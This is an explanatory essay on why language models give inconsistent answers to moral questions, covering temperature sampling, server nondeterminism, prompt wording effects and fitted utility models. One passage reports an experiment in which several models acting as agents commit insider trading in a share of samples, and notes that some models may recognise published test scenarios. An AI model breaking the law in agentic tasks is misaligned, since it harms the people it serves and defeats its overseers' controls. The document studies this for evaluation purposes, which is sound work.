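# Sampling randomness and prompt variation as sources of inconsistency in language-model values

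## How one model comes to give different answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a prompt and produces a reply piece by piece. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including any system instructions a developer has placed ahead of the user's question. Models answer questions of value, such as whether lying is ever right or how much a rich country owes to refugees, as readily as questions of fact. Researchers who want to know a model's values usually ask it such questions and record the replies. But the same model often gives more than one answer, because its reply can vary between runs of an identical prompt and can also change when someone alters the prompt.

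The trolley problem, a standard case in moral philosophy, shows both. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent the same prompt to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, in 1,000 separate requests. The prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of the replies and no in 30.7%. It avoided a direct answer in 26.1% and refused to answer in 1.7%.

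In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) then varied the wording, sending the same version of GPT-4o several forms of the question 100 times each. The model said yes 14% of the time on the original wording, 100% when he described the scenario instead of naming it, and 99% when he asked whether it is "morally permissible" to pull the lever. Most of the replies to the original wording that weren't yes were refusals or unclear answers (69%), so the rewording mainly changed whether the model gave a clear answer, and to a lesser degree which answer it gave.

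Early work tended not to separate the effects of sampling and wording. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The paper concludes that ChatGPT had no firm moral stance, which may well be right, but it gives no rates for repeated runs of the same wording, so a contradiction between two replies could have come from the change of wording or from chance.

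Three terms help distinguish sampling randomness from prompt variation. A sample is one answer drawn from the model for one prompt. The answer distribution is the probability of each possible answer, given a fixed prompt and fixed model settings. The verdict rate is the share of samples in which the model picks a given option, such as "yes".

### From scores to answers

A model does not pick between yes and no in one go. It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it adds one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

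$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure with the longer text as input. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why identical prompts can produce different replies even though the model has not changed.

Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no", and the logit of "yes" is higher by 1. The formula then gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$, which is 73% at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the logits and raises the probability to 88%, while a temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 62%. At very high temperatures, the probability approaches 50%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the probabilities.

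As the temperature falls towards 0, the higher-scoring option takes nearly all the probability. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at 0, and software given that setting always takes the token with the highest logit instead. This method is called greedy decoding. In the one-token example it returns "yes" every time, and a reader who saw only those replies could not tell whether the logits differed by 1 or by 10.

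Changing the temperature never changes which answer is most probable when the answer is a single token, but it can when the reply is longer. Suppose a reply can open in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and that the most likely opening always leads to a no while the other two always lead to a yes. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) takes the most likely opening and produces a no on every run. Sampling at the temperature that gave those probabilities produces a yes 60% of the time. So the answer a model gives at temperature 0 need not be its modal (most probable) answer at the temperature people actually use. This applies even more to models that write out long reasoning before they reply, because their answer comes after hundreds or thousands of sampled tokens.

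In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave seven models a published scenario in which an AI agent can commit insider trading, and drew 300 samples at each of eleven temperatures between 0 and 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of samples at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Three other models, including GPT-5, never did so at any temperature. Raising the temperature makes a model's less likely choices more frequent, but it has little effect when one choice has practically all the probability.

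### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text. On commercial servers it often doesn't, because computers store numbers such as logits to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer using standard precision adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

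The order of the arithmetic depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip's routines divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. A user's logits can therefore shift in their last digits depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to these changes in batch size. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that match to the last bit, which contradicts the usual explanation that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order.

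The shifts are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. A difference in a late digit can then change which token ranks first, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, everything afterwards may diverge. Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42.

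Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the remaining randomness as the temperature that would produce the same amount of variation in a perfectly repeatable system. They asked hosted models the same questions 100 times each at a nominal temperature of 0, measured how often the replies matched, and found the temperature at which small models on a stable local machine varied to the same degree. They estimated about 0.075 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical replies every time a question was repeated, for an estimate of 0, but was tested on only 30 questions. These are pilot figures, and the estimates for GPT-4.1-nano differed by a factor of two depending on which of two local models was used for comparison. Under the softmax formula, at a temperature of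 0.075, an option that trails by a full logit would be drawn about once in 600,000 times, and one that trails by a tenth of a logit about once in five.

When a model answers a value question, its verdict matters more than its exact wording, and the verdict varies less between runs. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each at temperature 0 on multiple-choice tests. On a test about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o's wording varied across the ten runs on every question, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of questions. On college mathematics, it did so on only 50%. Longer replies were associated with less agreement, which would make sense if each extra token is another chance for a near tie between candidate tokens.

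A model's name does not fully identify the system that answers, so a distribution of answers describes a particular deployed system at a particular time. Himmelreich had run the original trolley wording on GPT-4o 1,000 times on March 5, 2026 and got 30.3% yes. The 14% came nine days later, from the same prompt and the same listed version of the model. With that many samples, sampling error cannot plausibly explain a 16-point drop. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or some other layer around the model, but he did not record the identifier that might have confirmed it.

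### What counts as changing the prompt

People vary prompts in very different ways. They change the formatting, paraphrase the question (reword it while trying to keep everything relevant the same), move it into another deployment context (a different task, such as writing a news article or a forum post), assign the model a persona, or change the facts of the case. Changes in formatting or paraphrase should not affect the model's answer to a question about values, but new facts or a new persona may justify a different answer. It is less clear whether a new deployment context does.

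Formatting changes give the clearest examples of how a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which group of people to spare. Earlier research had labelled the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2" and inferred preferences about age, sex, number of lives and other factors from the choices. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" for Llama 2 7B chat, a small model from 2023, the measured preferences almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always either chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Whether an option is labelled with a number or a letter is morally irrelevant, so the reversal did not reflect a view about who should live.

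Edits of this sort also affect newer models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, padding characters, personas and paraphrases to standard test questions, and accuracy fell for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as well as for smaller systems. The paper counted an edit as harmless if it neither changed the correct answer nor removed information needed to reach it. Value questions have no established correct answer, so someone has to decide which features of the prompt are relevant, and that decision is partly a moral one.

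The difficulty shows up quickly with paraphrase. Himmelreich treated "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" as two attempts to elicit the same thing. Yet an act can be permissible without being what one should do, and a careful person might say yes to the second question and no to the first. In the footbridge version of the dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini said yes to the "permissible" wording 92% of the time, and almost never to the "should I" wordings. That could be instability, or it could be the ordinary distinction between what is allowed and what is advisable. (Himmelreich himself is wary of reading much into it, because in the original case GPT-4o-mini went on saying yes even when he swapped the meanings of yes and no.)

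van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found a similar grey area on a larger scale. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had another model rewrite them. Small edits, such as dropping a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of 4–13% in which the models disagreed with themselves on the unedited text. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers had checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. But someone telling a story in the first person is giving one side of it, and a reader may reasonably discount for that. Whether the third-person version is "the same case" depends on whether such discounting is proper.

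To count variation across wordings as error, researchers need a stricter rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all the variants to measure the same thing, so they must share the same task, content under judgment, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Under this rule, some of the most dramatic rewordings in this literature do not count as paraphrases.

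Deployment context changes the task itself. A user may want a one-word verdict, advice, or an editorial, and a person with settled convictions would write differently in each case. It is unclear whether the conviction expressed should differ too. van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three ways of posing their dilemmas, one of which gave only the story and did not ask for a verdict, as a troubled user might. Only 35.7% of the model's judgments matched across all three. Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement, because another model had to translate free-form advice into one of five verdicts, and two human readers who did the same agreed on only 66% of replies. But judgments from the two formats that did ask for a verdict still matched only 67.6% of the time.

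A user who gives a model a persona is asking for its answers to change. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told models to answer a political questionnaire as personas such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, and counted it as a failure when the answers did not move in the expected direction. They also varied the wording of each persona, and wanted the answers to stay the same when only the wording changed. Whether a persona should change an answer also depends on the question. Romanou and colleagues could treat an added persona as harmless because the right answer to a sum does not depend on who is doing it.

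A change in the facts of a case is the clearest legitimate reason for a model's verdict to change. Pfeffer and colleagues put the footbridge dilemma to GPT-4o 1,000 times, and it never answered yes and answered no 89% of the time. The death tolls are the same as in the lever version, but many people, and many moral philosophers, think that pushing a man to his death is worse than diverting a trolley, so a model that treats the two cases differently has not contradicted itself.

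Libert and colleagues varied both the wording and the stakes of prompts in one experiment. They tested nine models as AI agents in three scenarios, each with five paraphrases and five levels of stakes. In one scenario, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of samples at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which looks sensible. Elsewhere in the experiment, the same model's verdict rates differed by as much as 99 points between paraphrases at the same level of stakes. The two swings are about the same size, so a reader can tell that the first is responsiveness and the second is not only by judging what changed in the prompt.

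### Splitting the variance

For a fixed set of prompts, a standard result in probability called the law of total variance divides a model's inconsistency into the two parts. Record each yes as 1 and each no as 0. Let $p_s$ be the probability of a yes on prompt $s$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these over all the prompts, each counted equally. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\text{average of } p_s(1-p_s)}_{\text{within prompts}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_s}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

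The within-prompt variance measures how much samples from one fixed prompt disagree. It ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to 0.25, when the model is split evenly. The between-prompt variance measures how much the average answer varies from one prompt to another. The equation holds because the within term equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_s^2$, the between term equals the average of $p_s^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, and the averages of $p_s^2$ cancel when the terms are added.

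Two imaginary models each receive ten prompts that pose the same question. Model A answers yes with a probability of 70% on every prompt, so its within-prompt variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and its between-prompt variance is 0. Model B always answers yes on seven of the prompts and always answers no on the other three. Its answer to any given prompt never changes, so its within-prompt variance is 0. Its between-prompt variance is the variance of seven ones and three zeros, which is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21.

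| | Verdict rates on the ten prompts | Overall yes | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on all ten | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 100% on seven, 0% on three | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A study that reported only the overall rate would give the same figure for both models, but anyone who used them would notice the difference. Two samples from Model A on the same prompt disagree 42% of the time, while Model B's answer changes only when the wording does. A researcher who tested a single prompt would estimate the rate at about 70% for Model A and either 100% or 0% for Model B, however many samples she drew.

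Real models fall in between. GPT-4o answered yes to Himmelreich's four wordings of the lever question 14%, 14%, 100% and 99% of the time. If yes counts as 1 and any other reply as 0, the total variance is about 0.245, of which 0.063 lies within prompts and 0.183, about three-quarters, lies between them. For o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, the rates were 86%, 94%, 94% and 97%, and nearly all of the total variance of 0.067 lies within prompts. These shares would be different for another set of wordings, and Himmelreich picked some of these four because he expected them to make a difference.

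Estimating the two terms takes care because observed verdict rates also vary by chance. With ten samples per prompt, Model A's ten rates would vary around 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the model would look sensitive to wording when it is not. Libert and colleagues drew 100 samples for each paraphrase and subtracted the variation that chance alone would produce. In this report, "between-prompt variance" always means what remains after such a correction. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not make this correction and describe their figure for prompt effects as an upper limit. Debevc and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model, which requires access to those probabilities.

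Other studies measure the two kinds of variation in separate experiments. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling variation with ten runs of one prompt, and prompt variation with thirty wordings at temperature 0. The two figures can't be added to get a total, because changing the temperature moves variance from one to the other. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the study treats its sampling variation as undefined rather than zero, since otherwise a model that always refuses would appear to have firm opinions.

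This arithmetic does not settle what Model A or Model B values. One view is that a model's value is the answer it gives most often, and its other answers are noise. Another is that the value is the whole distribution of answers, so a report on Model A should give its 70–30 split. A third is that the value is a disposition, a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. On this view, one would look for Model B's value in how the seven prompts that produced one answer differ from the three that produced the other.

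## The view that a model's value is its most frequent answer

On this view, a model's value is its most frequent answer, and the percentages measure only how much noise there is. Model A, which answers yes to a question 70% of the time, would count as in favour, and the other 30% of its replies would count as noise.

The best reason to hold this view is that the randomness comes from outside the network. For a given prompt, the network's logits are fixed, apart from rounding, and chance enters only when separate software samples from them. A developer can change the temperature without altering the network, and doing so can move the probability of a yes from 73% to 88% or 62%. If those percentages were the model's values, the developer could change its values without retraining it or changing the prompt. Changing the temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which leaves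 their order unchanged, so the ranking seems to be the part that belongs to the model.

Some researchers build this assumption into their methods. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms to estimate how much each model would pay for a harbour view or a free minibar. They ran everything at temperature 0 and justified their statistical model by saying that variability in one model's answers "reflects sampling noise". They left out the GPT-5 family because those models don't accept that temperature setting.

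On many questions, a model's answers also vary little between samples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked eight models which of two patients should receive a kidney, presenting each of 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1. The share of responses that differed from a model's own majority choice ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The figure for people was 17.31%, but it measures disagreement between people, not inconsistency within one person. The setup also favoured consistency, because nine of the pairs differed in only one respect, such as age, and each model could see its earlier answers in the conversation.

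Rankings of many options can stay nearly the same when the temperature changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries two at a time. The rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 had an average correlation of at least 0.976 with the ranking at temperature 1, and countries moved by an average of about half a place at most.

### Sampling as noise added to a ranking

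In economics, random utility models are a standard way to describe a person who has a fixed ranking of options but doesn't always follow it. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. For example, a commuter who prefers the train gets more utility from it, but drives on mornings when the shocks favor driving by more than the difference in utility.

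In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that softmax sampling is exactly equivalent to a random utility model whose utilities are the logits. The shocks come from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the probability of a shock below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$, $T$ the temperature, and $\varepsilon_i$ an independent Gumbel shock for each token. The choice is then the token with the largest value of

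$$z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

To check that this gives the softmax probabilities, suppose first that the shock to token $i$ has the value $x$. Token $i$ beats token $j$ if $\varepsilon_j$ is less than $x + (z_i - z_j)/T$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-x}e^{(z_j-z_i)/T})$. The shocks are independent, so the probability that $i$ beats every other token is the product of these terms. Multiplying the product by the density of the shock, $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and integrating over all values of $x$ gives

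$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-K e^{-x}\right)dx, \qquad K=\sum_j e^{(z_j-z_i)/T}$$

The sum $K$ runs over all tokens, including $i$, because the density supplies the factor for $j=i$. Substituting $t=e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt$, which equals $1/K$. Multiplying the top and bottom of $1/K$ by $e^{z_i/T}$ gives the softmax formula.

The temperature sets the size of the shocks. At temperature 0 there are no shocks, so the model always picks the option with the highest logit. As the temperature rises, the shocks come to outweigh the differences between logits. Economists ordinarily have to infer utilities from choices, but anyone with access to a model's weights can read its logits directly.

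The proof shows that the noise reading is possible, but not that it is correct. Any set of positive probabilities has a random utility form, because using the logarithm of each probability as the option's utility and adding Gumbel shocks at temperature 1 reproduces the same probabilities. Someone who thinks a model's value is its whole answer distribution can therefore accept the entire proof. The logits for one prompt always form a consistent ranking, but this doesn't support the noise reading either, since any list of numbers does the same. A better test is whether rankings from separate prompts are consistent with each other.

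### What twelve models did

Buchanan and Foster ran that test on twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven had open weights and five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt described two or three investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token was the choice. They read the logits of the open models and estimated probabilities for most of the commercial ones from repeated samples at temperature 1. They also showed the options in different positions and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a position or label.

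The rankings were largely consistent. All twelve models satisfied monotonicity, meaning that they always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. Transitivity requires that a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Claude Haiku 4.5 satisfied it in 85.7% of the cases that tested it, and the other eleven models did so in at least 95.7%.

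The strength of the preferences was much less stable. When both options were the same portfolio, a model with no preference for a position or label should have split evenly between A and B. On an index where 1 means an even split and 0 means that one label gets all the probability, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. This should not change the odds between the first two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean that adding the third portfolio had changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

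These failures support the modal view more than they undermine it. Adding an irrelevant option or swapping labels can change a 95% preference into a 75% one without changing the modal answer. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models chose the same position after the options were swapped, which meant that position had decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had nearly equal utility. If irrelevant changes alter the percentages more easily than they alter the ranking of the options, that is a reason to identify the model's value with the ranking.

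Still, the 14% matters, because values affect choices most when there are trade-offs. We can predict that a model will take more money at less risk without knowing its attitude to risk. The high transitivity scores also describe an average over presentations, whereas a user sees only one.

### Fitting a utility to inconsistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues earlier applied the same idea to a far wider range of choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and always asked about each pair in both orders. This gave a probability for each pair, such as 80% for the fall in poverty over the kayak.

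They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities, using a Thurstonian model in which each outcome's utility is a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ instead of a single number. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, the model draws a value from each curve and chooses the outcome with the higher draw. Because the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean $d=\mu_x-\mu_y$ and variance $s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$. Outcome $x$ wins when this difference is positive, which has probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If $x$ has a mean 1 higher than $y$ and each variance is 0.5, $x$ wins 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, it wins 69% of the time. The outcome with the higher mean wins more often in both cases, so the means determine the ranking, while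 the variances affect only how consistently the higher-ranked outcome wins.

This is closely related to softmax sampling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that Gumbel shocks produce the logistic formula for a choice between two options, while Gaussian (bell-curve) shocks produce Thurstone's. The main practical difference is that Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise vary from one outcome to another.

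A model of this kind cannot represent a genuine cycle. Suppose a language model chose x over y, y over z and z over x, each 70% of the time. No three means can reproduce this. The best fit would make the means equal and predict an even split for every pair, treating a strong, repeatable pattern as noise. The utilities are therefore informative only if cycles are rare and the fit is good, and Mazeika and colleagues checked both.

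In February 2025, "Utility Engineering" reported that preference cycles among three sampled outcomes became less likely as models grew, with a probability below 1% in the largest models, and that fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted mean utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, as the modal view predicts. The study tested models up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later work has challenged how well such utilities carry over from one context to another.

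Mazeika and colleagues treat the effects of option order as noise, along with sampling randomness. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. It chose 10,000 dollars over the car in both orders, and the car over 1,000 dollars in both orders. They conclude that always answering "A" expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice, so they average the two orders to get 50%. Across many models, this averaging made the utilities better at predicting new choices.

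But GPT-4o's answer to each of the two car questions never changed, so the within-prompt variance was 0 and all the variance lay between prompts. Once the orders are averaged, the fitted utilities are the same as for a model that picks at random on every run. Interpreting this as indifference fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that position decided more choices as the options came closer in utility. However, a constant bonus for one position or label would produce the same pattern, because a small bonus changes the choice only when the options are close in utility. The options are close under either explanation, which is enough for the modal view here.

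### When the split is nearly even

A model that answers yes 51% of the time has the same most frequent answer as one that answers yes 99% of the time, but it would be odd to attribute the same value to both. It is also hard to tell which answer is more frequent when the split is this close. If the true rate of yes is 52%, about 45% of experiments with eleven samples will have a majority of no answers.

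Close splits are common in some settings. In one of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, an agent for a financial service must decide whether to answer a customer's question about data policy or just send a link. They scored each model's decisiveness from 0, for an even split, to 1, for the same answer every time. Six of nine models scored below 0.2. For a model with a constant verdict rate, a score that low means choosing each option between 28% and 72% of the time. Libert and colleagues regard such a model as unpredictable, because the same customer asking the same question gets opposite treatment on different runs.

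Greedy decoding makes this harder to see. Suppose a model answers yes with a probability of 55% on half of a set of wordings and 45% on the other half. At temperature 1, wording accounts for little of the variance, which is 0.2475 within prompts and 0.0025 between them. At temperature 0, a one-token answer is always yes on the first half and always no on the second, so the within-prompt variance falls to 0, the between-prompt variance rises to 0.25, and a 10-point difference becomes a 100-point difference. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluation, that lowering the temperature may only move variance in this way or may bias the estimate.

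A defender of the modal view can reply that a nearly even split means the top answers are nearly tied in the ranking, so the model has no strong value on the question. Similarly, a person who can't decide between two charities hasn't contradicted herself. This seems right, but telling a near tie from a firm preference requires knowing the size of the gap between the logits, which the modal view leaves out because it defines the value by the order of the answers alone. A sensible version of the view would report the modal answer with some measure of its margin. It would differ from the view that the value is the whole distribution mainly in what it calls the minority answers.

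### A ranking for one prompt

The argument from temperature compares runs of a single prompt. When the prompt changes, the network computes new logits, and their order may be different. The Gumbel derivation doesn't rule this out, because its utilities are the logits for one particular prompt.

Buchanan and Foster's own checks show how much the wording can matter. They summarised each model's attitude to risk with the formula

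$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is now a portfolio's expected return, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. They then put the same portfolios to the seven open models in a compact table instead of sentences. The estimate of $\beta$ for Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral, fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which took that model from the second most risk-averse of the seven to the least.

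Shifts of this size change modal answers. Take a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 25%. Under the formula, the safer one has the higher utility if $\beta$ is above 4/589, or about 0.0068. The fitted values therefore imply that Ministral 3 would usually choose the safer portfolio when it reads sentences and the riskier one when it reads a table. (Some things did hold across the wordings. Every estimate of $\beta$ stayed positive, and no model ever ranked a portfolio above one that beat it on both return and risk.)

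Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the differences between contexts. In its country comparisons, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested Llama 3.3 70B on six traits in five contexts and compared every pair of contexts on each trait, for 60 comparisons in total. At temperature 1, 22 of them showed a significant difference. At lower temperatures, between 25 and 31 did. With the sampling noise removed, the effect of context was, if anything, slightly easier to detect.

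One reply is to average over prompts before taking the most frequent answer, as Mazeika and colleagues did with option order. They also compared GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities across seven languages, misspelt and oddly punctuated prompts, different forms of the question, and different option labels, and found high correlations throughout. When the variants agree that well, it hardly matters which of them go into the average, but when they disagree, the choice of prompts can determine the result. Model B, which answers yes to seven wordings and no to three, is in favour if the ten wordings count equally, but against if they are weighted by use and most users write one of the three. Anyone defending averaging has to say which prompts count and how much, which can't be determined from the logits.

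### Answers that follow written reasoning

Temperature never changes which single token is most likely, but it can change which answer is most likely when a model writes out its reasoning first, as many current models do. Suppose such a model must advise someone whether to report a friend's tax fraud, and its first token commits it to one of three lines of reasoning. At temperature 1, it has a 40% chance of starting from loyalty and concluding no, a 35% chance of starting from the law and concluding yes, and a 25% chance of starting from the harm to other taxpayers and also concluding yes. At other temperatures, the softmax raises each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

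| Temperature | No | Yes | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | No |
| 0.25 | 58% | 42% | No |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% | Yes |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | Yes |

The most frequent answer switches at a temperature of about 0.38. The ranking of the three paths is the same at every temperature, as the argument for the modal view requires, but the ranking of the two verdicts changes because, depending on the temperature, two less likely paths can have a higher combined probability than the most likely one.

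Real replies branch many more times than this. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a text in which the most likely word has a probability of 45% at every step. Sampling would then match the greedy text for ten words in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues on similar grounds that greedy decoding can produce a line of reasoning that few of the model's samples follow.

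Using a model's most frequent answer instead of its greedy one can change its test scores. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes sampling up to 256 solutions to a mathematics problem and taking the most common final answer, which did considerably better than greedy decoding. The paper's explanation is that there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so correct solutions are more likely to agree on an answer. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a yes-or-no question about values, which has at most one wrong answer. The majority answer to such a question shows what is typical of the model, but there is no similar reason to think it is the better answer.

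The insider-trading experiment by Libert and colleagues is the most direct evidence that temperature can change a model's moral choices. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of lawbreaking rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell at higher temperatures. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7% to about 30%, with more than half of the increase coming before temperature 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the law in 59–76% of samples at all temperatures, slightly less often at the higher ones. Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the law.

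In a fixed choice between two tokens, raising the temperature makes the lower-ranked option steadily more frequent but never takes it past 50%. DeepSeek's rate instead peaked at 53.3% and then declined. With 300 samples, that peak is too close to 50% to show that the modal answer had switched, but the rise and fall suggest that the temperature was changing which paths the model took to its decision.

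Setting the temperature to 0 did not show the ranking clearly either. Libert and colleagues repeated runs of 300 samples six times and found that the violation rate varied by 3–10 points from run to run, no less at temperature 0 than at higher settings. Such variation is expected at ordinary temperatures, because chance alone gives a rate near 50% a standard deviation of about 3 points, but perfect greedy decoding would give none. Mistral Small's rate at temperature 0 was somewhere between 59% and 76%, so the supposedly deterministic setting produced both answers many times. Rounding differences of the kind described earlier could explain this if near ties are common in the model's reasoning.

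A defender could restrict the view to one-token answers. Buchanan and Foster similarly limit their claims to the preference a model has before it reasons. When they let four small models write out their reasoning first, the estimates of risk aversion fell by more than 40% for two models and rose by about a quarter for the other two. The bias towards one position grew in all four. The restriction keeps the mathematics exact but leaves out the answers that users of reasoning models receive.

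The alternative is to define a model's value as its most frequent final answer at the temperature in use, instead of its answer under greedy decoding. This makes no difference for the three models that never broke the law, because every temperature gives the same result, though Libert and colleagues caution that these models may have learned to recognise a published scenario. In the tax example, however, a developer who lowers the temperature from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the model's value from yes to no without changing the network, which the argument from a fixed ranking was supposed to rule out.

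## The view that a model's value is its whole distribution of answers

On this view, Model A's value is the 70–30 split itself, and nobody has to decide which of its answers is the real one.

One argument for this view is that even a model's uncommon answers can reach many people. A person might face a hard moral question a few times in her life, but a deployed model may answer it a million times in a month. If 5% of those replies advise people to hide a gambling debt from a spouse, the model gives that advice 50,000 times. Similarly, a bank that rejected 5% of good applicants at random would have a weak defense if it pointed out that it approved the rest.

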